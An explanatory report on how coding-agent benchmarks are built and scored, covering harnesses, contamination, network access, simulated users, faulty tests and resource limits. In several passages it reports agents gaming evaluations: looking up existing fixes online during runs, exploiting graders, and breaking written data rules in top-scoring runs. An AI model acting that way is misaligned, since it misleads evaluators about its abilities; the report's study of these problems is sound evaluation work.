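# Designing evaluations of coding agents: internet access, tools, follow-up questions and multi-turn sessions

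## What a coding-agent test consists of and which conditions can vary

A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Developers use them to fix bugs, add features and, increasingly, write whole programs. To compare agents, researchers and companies run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic checks of whether the agent's code works. The result is usually a single number, the share of tasks solved, which depends on both the model and how the evaluator set up the test. For example, the same model may do much better with an internet connection, six hours and a user who can answer questions than with no network, twenty minutes and a one-line request.

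The tasks have grown since 2021, when Chen and colleagues published HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) described such problems as mostly self-contained and solvable in a few lines. It took its own tasks from real repositories, the version-controlled stores of a project's code, which held some 3,000 files on average. Claude 2, the best model in its first results, solved about 2% of the tasks. Scores have since risen sharply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reported a rise from 40% to over 80% within one year on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators had checked. Among newer benchmarks, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a finished program, such as the database SQLite, and requires it to write the source code from scratch. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal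 and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) add a simulated user, a language model that plays the developer and sends further messages as the work goes on. Such tests are still the exception, and in October 2026 *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, 2026) stated that evaluators typically give coding agents a single, well-formulated prompt.

### The parts of a test

A language model only produces text, so a coding agent also needs a harness, the non-learned software around the model (many papers say "scaffold"). The harness gives the model the request, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns their output until the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit.

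Harnesses differ in what they offer the model. Terminus 2, the reference harness of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks such as compiling software or training a model, has a single tool, a terminal. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* that at each step the model receives the current terminal output and replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan and commands, which the harness types into the terminal. SWE-agent adds a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that checks code for errors. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite scores for GPT-4o of 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with another harness, Agentless. GPT-4o is an old model, but a ten-point gap between harnesses running the same model helps explain why Anthropic treats an agent's score as a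 score for the harness and model together.

The agent works inside a container, an isolated software environment with its own files and installed programs, so that every attempt can start from the same state. For a repository task, the container holds the project's code at the base commit, the saved version the agent begins with. The agent also receives a request, but not the reference solution or the tests used to grade its work.

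Most of these parts appear in the file layout of Harbor, a framework on which Terminal-Bench, SWE-Interact and SWE-DIVE run. Harbor's *Overview* defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script, with a reference solution stored alongside. In each attempt, called a trial, Harbor starts the environment, the agent works in it, and the test script checks what the agent left behind and writes a numerical reward. If the reference solution passes the tests, the evaluator knows that the task is solvable.

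Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of messages, commands and results, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. In its example, a booking agent tells the customer the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Likewise, in a coding test, a closing message that everything works earns no credit if the tests fail. Because a model's output varies from run to run, one trial per task gives a noisy score, so Anthropic recommends several.

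### One SWE-bench task, from issue to verdict

To build their tasks, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request filed on GitHub) and that edited the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after the developers' fix and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

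Each surviving pull request provides the parts of a test. The base commit is the state of the code just before the change. The request is the issue text, with only the comments written before the developers' first commit, so that later discussion does not reveal the fix. The hidden tests are the changes to test files, and the gold patch is the rest of the developers' change.

One task concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue described how an extension named napoleon formatted the heading "Other Parameters" incorrectly when a certain setting was on, and it quoted the code that was probably at fault. SWE-Llama, a model the researchers had trained for this kind of work, received the issue and the full text of the files that the gold patch edits, 1,558 lines in all. This made the task easier, since a developer would first have to find those files. The model had no tools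 and wrote its patch in one go. It changed the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the gold patch checks the setting first.

To score a patch, the evaluation program restores the base commit, installs the project, adds the developers' tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. In the Sphinx case, the test that checks the documentation Sphinx produces with the setting off failed, so the patch was scored "not resolved". A human reviewer might have called the patch nearly right and asked for a one-line correction, but the scoring allows neither partial credit nor a correction.

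The rule behind the verdict uses two lists of tests, which the researchers drew up in advance by running the tests with and without the gold patch:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail at the base commit and pass once the gold patch is in place. They check whether the requested change works.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch. They check that the agent has not broken anything else.

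A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes on the agent's final code, and a test that is missing from the results counts as failed. If F_i and P_i are the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests of task i, then over N tasks:

resolve rate = (number of tasks i in which all tests in F_i and P_i pass) / N

The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so most of the tests check that existing behavior still works. A patch that does everything the issue asked but breaks one old test scores zero, the same as a patch that changes nothing. A pass is still weaker evidence than this strict scoring suggests because, as Brand and Denain point out, a patch can satisfy all the listed tests and still introduce bugs that no test covers.

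The two lists apply only when the agent starts with existing code. In ProgramBench the agent starts with no source code, so its code has no earlier behavior to preserve. Yang and colleagues instead run the original program and the agent's version on the same inputs and compare their behavior, with a median of 770 tests per task. A task again counts as resolved only if every test passes.

### Two meanings of "multi-turn" and two of "offline"

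Anthropic uses "multi-turn" to describe an agent working with its computer, where the model calls a tool, reads the result and calls another. Raghavendra and colleagues use it to describe an agent exchanging messages with its user. The two counts are largely unrelated. When Raghavendra and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the complete request at the start, it took about 109 steps per task on average, with no further user messages. When a simulated user revealed the same requirements gradually, it took about 425 steps. Across the models tested, these gradual exchanges averaged around seven user messages.

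In the rest of this report, a step is one exchange between the agent and the computer. A multi-turn session is a test in which a user sends further messages that answer the agent's questions, correct the request or add to it. A one-shot task gives the agent the whole request at the start, but can still take hundreds of steps.

The term "offline" can also be confusing, because it doesn't always refer to the agent's network connection. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, an account of testing at the company behind the Cursor code editor, calls a fixed suite of tasks "offline" and experiments on live customer traffic "online". *SWE-chat* (2026), which presents a collection of real coding sessions, uses "offline evaluation" for tests in which simulated users replace live ones.

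In this report, an offline run is one in which the agent has no network access, and an open-network run is one in which it can reach the public internet. Terminal-Bench lets its agents go online, so its runs are open-network runs, even though it is an offline evaluation in Jain's terms. An offline run can include a simulated user, because the evaluator can let the agent exchange messages only with that user.

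### Contamination in training and during the run

An agent can also score well because it already knows the answer or finds it during the test. Training contamination means the model saw the task or its solution during training. Brand and Denain rate this risk as high for SWE-bench Verified because its repositories are public and half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier. Jain reports that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark after finding, among other faults, that leading models could reproduce gold patches from memory.

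Runtime contamination occurs when an agent finds the solution during the test, either online or in files left in its environment. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that the most frequent loophole is finding solutions on the internet, and sets the reward for such trials to zero. Leftover files are a less obvious source. For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues compiled each program in one container and copied only the finished program into a new one, because traces of the build could have revealed the original code.

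Memorized solutions and solutions looked up during a run need different remedies. Jimenez and colleagues proposed refreshing SWE-bench with issues newer than a model's training data. This deals with memorized solutions, but the fixes for recent issues are also public, and an agent with internet access can look them up. Cutting off the network prevents this but doesn't affect what the model has memorized. Lookups are also easier to detect, because a download during the run normally appears in the transcript, while a patch recalled from training can look just like one the model worked out.

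### The conditions an evaluator sets

An evaluator can vary five main conditions without changing the underlying problem: network access, tools, time and computing power, the completeness of the request, and replies from a user. Several of these can be set with a few lines in a settings file. In Harbor, each task's file specifies the time limits for the agent and for the tests, the number of processors, the memory, and whether the container has internet access.

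Respected benchmarks differ on internet access. The Terminal-Bench team gives agents open internet access in version 3.0, arguing that agents show their abilities best with all their tools, but instructs them not to look for solutions to the tasks. Yang and colleagues run their containers without an internet connection.

Time limits vary widely even within one benchmark. *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of terminal agents, reports limits of 6 to 200 minutes per task for Terminal-Bench 2.1. These limits are part of the difficulty. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) removed the score of a company that had altered time limits, and compared this to giving a student extra time in an exam.

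The request can range from a hint to a full specification. SWE-bench issues average 195 words and often include code that reproduces the bug. Jain describes Cursor's internal tasks as deliberately short, because developers write to agents that way. SWE-Interact starts with a brief, vague overview and gives the complete specification to a simulated user, who can search the agent's files and changes. The simulated user comments on the work and adds requirements one at a time until the agent has them all.

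| Benchmark | Network | Tools | Time and compute | Request | User replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, as first run in 2023 | None | None; the model writes one patch | One response, within the model's input limit | Full issue text | None |
| Terminal-Bench | Open internet (versions 2.0 and 3.0) | A terminal; entrants choose the harness | 6 to 200 minutes per task (version 2.1) | Full instruction | None |
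| ProgramBench | Blocked | A terminal, through a minimal harness | 6 hours, 1,000 steps, 20 processors, 60 GB of memory | A program and its documentation; the agent finds out the details by running it | None |
| SWE-Interact | Harbor's setting for each task | Mostly the model maker's own harness, plus a tool for messaging the user | 144 to 425 steps used on average, depending on the model | Vague at first | Simulated user adds requirements and reviews the code |

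Comparing scores from different rows cannot isolate the effect of any one condition. ProgramBench and Terminal-Bench differ in network access, but also in the kind of task, the time allowed and the harness, so a gap between their scores provides almost no evidence about the effect of internet access. SWE-Interact allows a better comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues took 25 tasks from each of three one-shot benchmarks, kept the environments and the final checks, and changed how the request reaches the agent. A difference in scores between the two versions therefore has fairly few possible causes, although the simulated user's behavior is one of them.

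Conditions also change within a single benchmark over time. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which has 66 tasks according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, changed both the task set and the resources available to the agent, and the Terminal-Bench team requires new runs after such changes. SWE-bench has changed more while keeping its name. In 2023, a model read the files it was given and wrote one patch. The harnesses that Brand and Denain describe let the model search the repository and edit files, and some of them check for errors at run time or generate several solutions before choosing one.

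## Deciding what the score should stand for

No combination of these settings is realistic for every purpose, so an evaluator has to decide what the score should stand for before choosing one. An offline run suits a researcher who wants to know how well a model reasons about unfamiliar code. The same run is a poor guide to how the agent will perform at a company whose developers keep a browser open all day.

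What the score stands for can change which agent ranks first. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks with a simulated user. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in a single turn (31.9%), while GPT-6-Astra had solved the most by the eighth turn (81.9%). A buyer who wants a finished patch from one message could reasonably pick a different agent from a buyer whose developers will stay in the conversation.

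Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the agent needs that capability to succeed. One task they audited required a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. The agent submitted the best known design, which was already public, and received full marks. It left no sign of having searched for a design itself. Using the public design would have been sensible at work, but it is not evidence that the agent can discover sorting networks.

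This can happen even if the agent breaks no rule. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore judges such cases by what the evaluator meant to measure. The *Background* to its review of cheating in agent tests treats whether the model knew better as a separate question. CAISI's standard only works if the evaluator has decided what the score should stand for.

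### Four claims and the conditions they require

**The agent can work out a solution unaided.** The agent gets a complete request and no outside information during the run. The evaluator installs all the necessary software in advance, closes the network except for the connection to the model, and removes anything in the container that reveals the fix. For example, the research group Epoch AI runs *SWE-bench Verified* without network access and deletes all repository history later than the original issue.

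When the network is closed, the agent can't open the links or images that some issues contain. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts this loss on the grounds that leaked solutions are the greater risk. An evaluator could restore much of the missing information by copying the linked material into the request. Even then, "unaided" describes only the run itself, because the model may remember the fix from training.

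**The agent can do the task with an engineer's usual resources.** The agent needs documentation, web search and packages, but it must not be able to reach the existing solution. *BeyondSWE* (2026) includes tasks that depend on information missing from the repository. Its search-enabled setup gives the agent one tool for searching the web and another for fetching and summarizing pages. A blocklist for search results and terminal commands keeps the agent from reaching the original issue and pull request. Evaluators can also use tasks from private repositories, which have no public fix to find. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain prefers this approach for Cursor's own tests because it lets agents use their tools much as they would at work.

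**The agent can work with a developer.** The evaluator withholds part of the request and supplies a user who knows the withheld part. The amount withheld affects what the agent has to do. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that earlier tests with a user mostly began with a reasonably clear goal and a few deliberate gaps, so the agent only had to notice what was missing. In their test, the agent has to find out what the goal is. The simulated user runs in a separate container so that the agent can't read the full specification.

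**The agent is useful in practice.** A score supports this claim only if the tasks resemble the work people actually give to agents and the verdict comes from someone who would have to maintain the code. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, project maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers turn down some human work too, so METR divided the agents' merge rate by 68%, the merge rate for the reference patches. METR also notes that the models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the agent could never have produced an acceptable patch.

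"Useful" also depends on who the users are. *RealClawBench* (2026) compared existing benchmarks with 76,155 sessions from users of one agent, OpenClaw. Many of the benchmarks had too few requests that depended on the user's own files or the current state of their system. The researchers describe this as a comparison with "one deployed population, not universal realism", and any claim that an agent is useful should be limited in the same way.

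### The argument for open access

Some evaluators leave the network open on grounds of realism. Their argument has four premises:

1. A score should predict how the agent will perform at work.
2. At work, engineers and their agents use the web.
3. An agent without the web faces conditions it will rarely meet, so its score partly reflects an artificial skill, namely coping without references.
4. Opening the network during the test restores the conditions of work.

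The first premise fits the last three claims but not the claim about unaided work. A researcher may want artificial conditions to isolate one ability, as in a laboratory experiment.

The second is true, though heavy web use seems to be uncommon. In *SWE-chat*, the collection of real coding sessions, web search and fetch tools made up only 0.3% of about two million tool calls. Terminal commands that use the network, such as downloading files or logging in to another machine, made up another 1.6%. The effect of internet access could still be large, because these figures leave out most package installations and a single lookup can decide a task. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, agents in its tests mostly used the internet to install packages, but they also consulted documentation, particularly in cybersecurity tasks.

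How far the third premise holds depends on the task. An agent loses little by working offline if the container already has every package and the repository contains enough information to understand the code. In the *BeyondSWE* tasks that need outside information, banning internet access would remove part of what the agent needs.

CAISI's reply addresses the fourth premise. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish two ways an agent can get an undeserved score. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. In solution contamination, as CAISI defines it, the agent solves a task using information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in the real setting the test imitates. This corresponds to runtime contamination in this report.

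Most bug-fixing benchmarks use old bugs that someone has since fixed. An agent with open internet access can look up the fix, which is impossible for an engineer facing a new bug because nobody has written the fix yet. Open access therefore doesn't reproduce the conditions engineers work under.

CAISI left the network open in its runs of SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed, and OpenAI's o3 used the connection to read newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. This happened in only two of 498 tasks. Such lookups were far more common in an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of documentation tasks. An audit found that 31% of runs had retrieved the pull request behind the task, even though the researchers had disguised the project's identity. They now block the network, but accept that internet access can be valuable in ordinary use.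 Jain found that some newer models score much lower without it.

### What the reply leaves standing

The agent should not have access to the answer, but that is no reason to withhold documentation, the source code of other libraries or older forum discussions. An engineer could have read all of these on the day the bug report arrived. A practical test for any resource is whether the engineer could have accessed it before the fix. Later releases of the project fail this test, even when the agent gets them through an ordinary package installer.

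CAISI makes a similar distinction in its cybersecurity tests. In CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a known software flaw, and CAISI's instructions used to forbid looking up any additional information about that flaw. The instructions now allow agents to download and inspect the program's source code, since human researchers would often do so, but still forbid looking up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. CAISI warns that rules that prevent legitimate strategies can also distort a score.

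CAISI nevertheless chose to run its coding tests fully offline. The reply alone is also consistent with allowing internet access and blocking the solution, so this choice rests on a further judgment about effort. Where agents mainly need the internet to install packages, an evaluator can install them beforehand instead of finding every page that might contain the fix.

Sometimes looking up the fix is the right thing to do. If a developer's program fails because of a library bug that the maintainers fixed last month, a good engineer would find the fix and upgrade. A test of that skill should leave the fix reachable, and a pass would show that the agent can find and apply existing work. Jain likewise accepts that broad access may be part of the task, and objects only when it changes what the score means.

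### What real use looks like

The third and fourth claims depend on facts about how developers use agents. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University collected the *SWE-chat* dataset from public GitHub repositories whose developers chose to log their sessions with a tool called Entire. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts from 589 users in 707 repositories. About 69% of the sessions come from Anthropic's Claude Code.

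Raghavendra and colleagues, who drew on this collection, describe the first instruction in most real sessions as often brief, incomplete or vague. Wu and colleagues studied different data, 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant that its maker had deployed internally. Of the 13,530 sessions that changed code, about 53% opened with a clear description of the symptom and no view of its cause. The two accounts are compatible because a clear description can still be incomplete. For example, "Exported dates are one day early" leaves out how to reproduce the problem, which file is at fault and what else must keep working.

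Developers often intervene after that. In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They interrupted it in another 4.5% of turns. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file. When the agent began running installation commands instead, the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

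The most common type of user, which the researchers call an expert nitpicker, keeps a stable goal and makes precise corrections to how the agent carries it out. Vague requesters give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent, while mind changers alter the goal partway through. Mind changers account for only 4.6% of vibe coding sessions, in which the agent writes over 99% of the committed code, and 8.0% of other sessions.

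These figures are approximate because language models assigned the labels. On 100 prompts that people had also labeled, the chosen model's labels matched theirs 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback at all. For user types, the agreement was 69%. Even with errors of this size, users probably do correct agents often, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

The requests also go well beyond fixing bugs. Understanding existing code was the most common specific purpose, at 18.2% of prompts, followed by version-control work at 12.6%, and debugging and writing new code at 12.1% each. The resolve rate on bug fixes therefore measures only a modest part of how useful an agent is in practice.

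SWE-chat contains no private company code, and its users are early adopters of a new logging tool. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool. Sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent wrote may also be missing, because logs reach the collection only when the developer commits them. This probably makes the agents look more successful than they were.

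Other collections fill some of these gaps. *Programming by Chat* (2026) covers 11,579 sessions by 899 developers using assistants inside code editors, though again from public repositories. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions, but 5,785 of them come from SWE-chat, so it adds less independent evidence than its size suggests. To make a claim about a particular company's developers, an evaluator would do better to sample that company's own sessions.

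### One bug, four tests

Wu and colleagues illustrate their simulated user with an export function that produces dates one day early because the code converts the time zone twice. Suppose a public project had this bug and its maintainers fixed it three years ago. An evaluator could turn it into a test of each claim as follows.

| Claim | Request | Network and files | User | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
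| Works it out unaided | Full bug report with steps to reproduce | No internet; packages installed; later history removed | None | Hidden tests |
| Uses an engineer's usual resources | The same report | Documentation, search and packages; the fix and later releases blocked | None | The same tests |
| Works with a developer | "The export looks off." | The same as in the one-shot test used for comparison | Simulated user who knows the symptom and reviews the work | The same tests, with the number of turns reported |
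| Is useful in practice | Whatever the developer actually writes | The developer's normal access | A real developer | Maintainers' review |

In the first test, the agent has to follow a date through the export code and find the second conversion. In the second test, it can also check the date library's manual to see whether a function already converts the time zone. The tests differ only in the resources available, so the difference between their scores over many such tasks estimates how much those resources help the agent.

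The third test starts from a complaint that doesn't mention dates. The agent can ask what looks wrong or run the export and inspect the result. The user may also mislead it. In one of Wu and colleagues' versions, the user insists that the time zone is fine and blames the template. An agent that trusts this guess will edit the wrong file, even if it would have solved the one-shot version easily.

An old bug is a poor basis for the fourth test, because the project no longer needs the fix. The evaluator would do better to find a similar bug reported this week and let the agent work on it with the person who needs the repair. The agent can then have internet access, since there is no finished fix to copy. There are also no hidden tests yet, which is one reason the maintainers have to judge the result. A single repaired export would still be little evidence of usefulness, so the evaluator would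 need many tasks, in roughly the same mix that those developers bring to the agent.

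## Making the task solvable and the conditions equal for every agent

Once an evaluator has decided what the score should stand for, the test still has to be fair to the agent. Fairness makes three demands:

- A capable engineer could pass the tests using only what the agent receives.
- The agent can learn in advance what counts as success, what is forbidden and when the run ends.
- Agents whose scores will appear side by side get equivalent tools, memory, time and attempts.

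Solvability and equal conditions are separate requirements. If every agent gets the same impossible task, the comparison is even, but their scores understate what they can do.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of both faulty tests and training contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. In 59.4% of the audited tasks, the reviewers found flaws in the tests or the task description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible.

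The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that only one particular implementation could pass. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the agent has to make a diagram generator read type hints. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which appears nowhere in the task description. An agent that writes the same function under another name fails before any test of its behavior can run.

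Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests that covered more than the request. For example, one task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The benchmark's request describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages apply to tasks that o3 found hard, so they overstate the problem for the benchmark as a whole. OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. An agent that worked only from the request should therefore score no more than about 84%, but newer models score higher. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 458 of 492 tasks without network access. Even if it passed every task in which the audit found no flaw, it must also have passed about 40 of the flawed ones.

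Some of those passes may be good guesses based on the project's naming habits, and the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly. Other passes probably came from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter name that the request didn't state, and the model's reasoning included the approximate Django version that introduced the parameter. An unstated requirement therefore favors models that saw the fix during training.

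OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on the requests, the tests and the models' attempts. Investigator agents that could run the code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes flaws that the filter missed.

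Some broken tasks lower scores and others raise them. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading requests make correct code fail. Tests that check too little let incomplete code pass, and the engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. We therefore can't tell from the 30% figure alone whether published scores were too low or too high.

### Repairing the request or the test

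An evaluator who finds an unfair task can drop it, add what is missing from the request, or change the test. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, mostly added to the requests. If a hidden test checks behavior that the gold patch adds, the revised request has to state that behavior, but not how the developers implemented it. The team left the tests almost unchanged, reasoning that weakening a test to fit the request changes what the benchmark measures. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the developers happened to write their code, because a complete request would have given away the solution.

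One task asked the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the agent was to use the name of its folder instead. Agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". After the team changed the request to say that the ".app" suffix should be removed, all five systems it tried solved the task, which no earlier configuration had solved.

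To check each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the edited request. The repair was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is better evidence that a task is solvable than the usual check, which confirms only that the gold patch passes. The gold patch passes in the pylint task too, which shows that a solution exists but not that anyone could write it from the request.

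The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Together, these make up 66% of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's estimate. However, 228 of the repairs were to the grading setup or the container, such as fixing a script that ran the whole test suite and exhausted the memory. Without these repairs, the share falls to about 34%. On the 642 remaining tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 99.4%. Scores rose partly because the team removed tasks and gave agents fuller requests, so the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

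Wu and colleagues take the opposite approach in UserSWE, where the evaluator can adapt the test to the agent's code. In one task the agent wrote a correct function for estimating a battery's charge but gave it a different name from the one in the gold patch. The framework handles such cases in four steps:

1. A judging model writes an equivalent test, which looks for the agent's function but keeps the expected inputs and outputs.
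2. The framework runs this test and the existing regression tests on the agent's code. All of them must pass.
3. It runs the new test on the unmodified code at the base commit, where the test must fail. Otherwise the test says nothing about the fix.
4. A model from a different developer checks that the new test still covers everything the request asked for.

Wu and colleagues report that 51.2% of such requests succeeded. Of the 62 that did not, 47 failed because the agent's code didn't pass even the rewritten tests or broke something else, 6 because the new test also passed on the original code, and 9 because the new test left out required behavior. Running the code decided most of the refusals, but every approval rests partly on a model's judgment. The two judging models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, are also among the agents the benchmark ranks. Wu and colleagues swap the models' roles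 between tasks, which reduces any favoritism but doesn't rule it out.

For a one-shot task, adding the missing details to the request is simpler and gives every agent the same information. Equivalent tests suit an evaluation that deliberately omits details, because adding them would remove what the evaluation is meant to test.

Dan and colleagues also had a language model read the failed runs of four strong agent configurations, which exposed 39 suspicious tasks that comparing the request with the tests had missed. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built similar scanners and checked them against human reviewers. The scanners did worst at spotting broken tools. The better of two models caught 74% of the real cases, but most of its flags were false, because failed commands are a normal part of an agent's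 work and some benchmarks deliberately include a faulty setup. A person still has to confirm the flags. Mohl and colleagues calculate that an evaluator who reads about 75 transcripts and finds no flaw can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of runs have one.

### Telling the agent the rules

An agent can lose credit for finished work under a time-limit rule it wasn't told about. Dan and colleagues gave each run 50 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the limit in 78 runs, and 65 of those patches passed. In contrast, *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) counts a run that exceeds two hours as unresolved, and *TML-Bench* (2026), a data-science benchmark, records a timeout even if the agent has left a submission file. Under such a rule, Gemini's score would have dropped from 94.9% to about 85%. An agent that knows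 the rule can save a working version early and stop in time.

Telling an agent about a limit doesn't necessarily raise its score. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports an experiment that separately varied whether a cap on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) was enforced and whether the agent knew about it. With enforced caps, resolve rates ranged from 63.0% under the tightest to 82.4% under the loosest. Agents that knew about an enforced cap scored 2.8 and 4.2 points lower, at the two levels tested, than agents that didn't. Only the difference under the tight cap was statistically distinguishable from zero. The wording of an announcement is therefore also a test condition, and it should be the same for every agent.

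The agent also needs to know facts about its environment that it can't easily discover, such as a missing network connection or an exact software version. Dan and colleagues added such facts to five requests.

Clear rules also give the evaluator grounds for disqualifying a result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays and gave them written rules on which data the program could learn from. The final program broke those rules in 10 of 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores. Without written rules, the researchers would have had to accept those results or exclude them based on a standard the agents had never seen.

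### Memory and processors

Agents' scores may not be comparable if they run the same tasks on different machines. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

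The cause was how the two systems enforced the same limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed exactly that amount and killed the container as soon as it used more. The provider behind the leaderboard allowed brief overruns, so a momentary spike in memory could end a run on Anthropic's cluster but not on the provider's system.

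Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource levels with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It reported detailed results for three of them:

| Resources allowed | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No difference beyond noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

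Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed because most of the agents that crashed were not on track to solve the task. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The additional successes came from agents that could now use memory-intensive methods, so the task had become easier.

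In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works when memory is generous, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library and succeed under either limit. A tight limit favors methods that use little memory, while a generous one also rewards agents that make good use of memory-intensive tools. Either can be reasonable to measure if the evaluator publishes the limit.

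The effect is smaller where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench tasks ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends setting two resource values for each task: a guaranteed amount and a higher threshold at which the system stops the container. The evaluator should choose them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until evaluators document and match their settings. Its staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the connection to the model slows down under heavy traffic. They didn't measure this, but spreading each agent's runs over several days is an easy precaution.

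### Time, steps and money

Time limits can affect scores even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that over half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench ended in a timeout, and the share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Claude Code. When the limits were made up to 32 times as long, few timeouts remained except among small models, and most of the tasks still unsolved appear to have been beyond the agents tested. At the standard limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in Codex, the company's own harness, than in Terminus 2, but most of that gap was due to the time allowed.

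Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives agents eight hours for each task, and the strongest models now rarely run out of time. This is sensible if the score should show what an agent can eventually do, but it hides how long the agent takes. TML-Bench tests each task at 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, because producing a quick first version and improving it step by step are different abilities. An evaluator who cares about speed can likewise test at several time limits and report a score for each.

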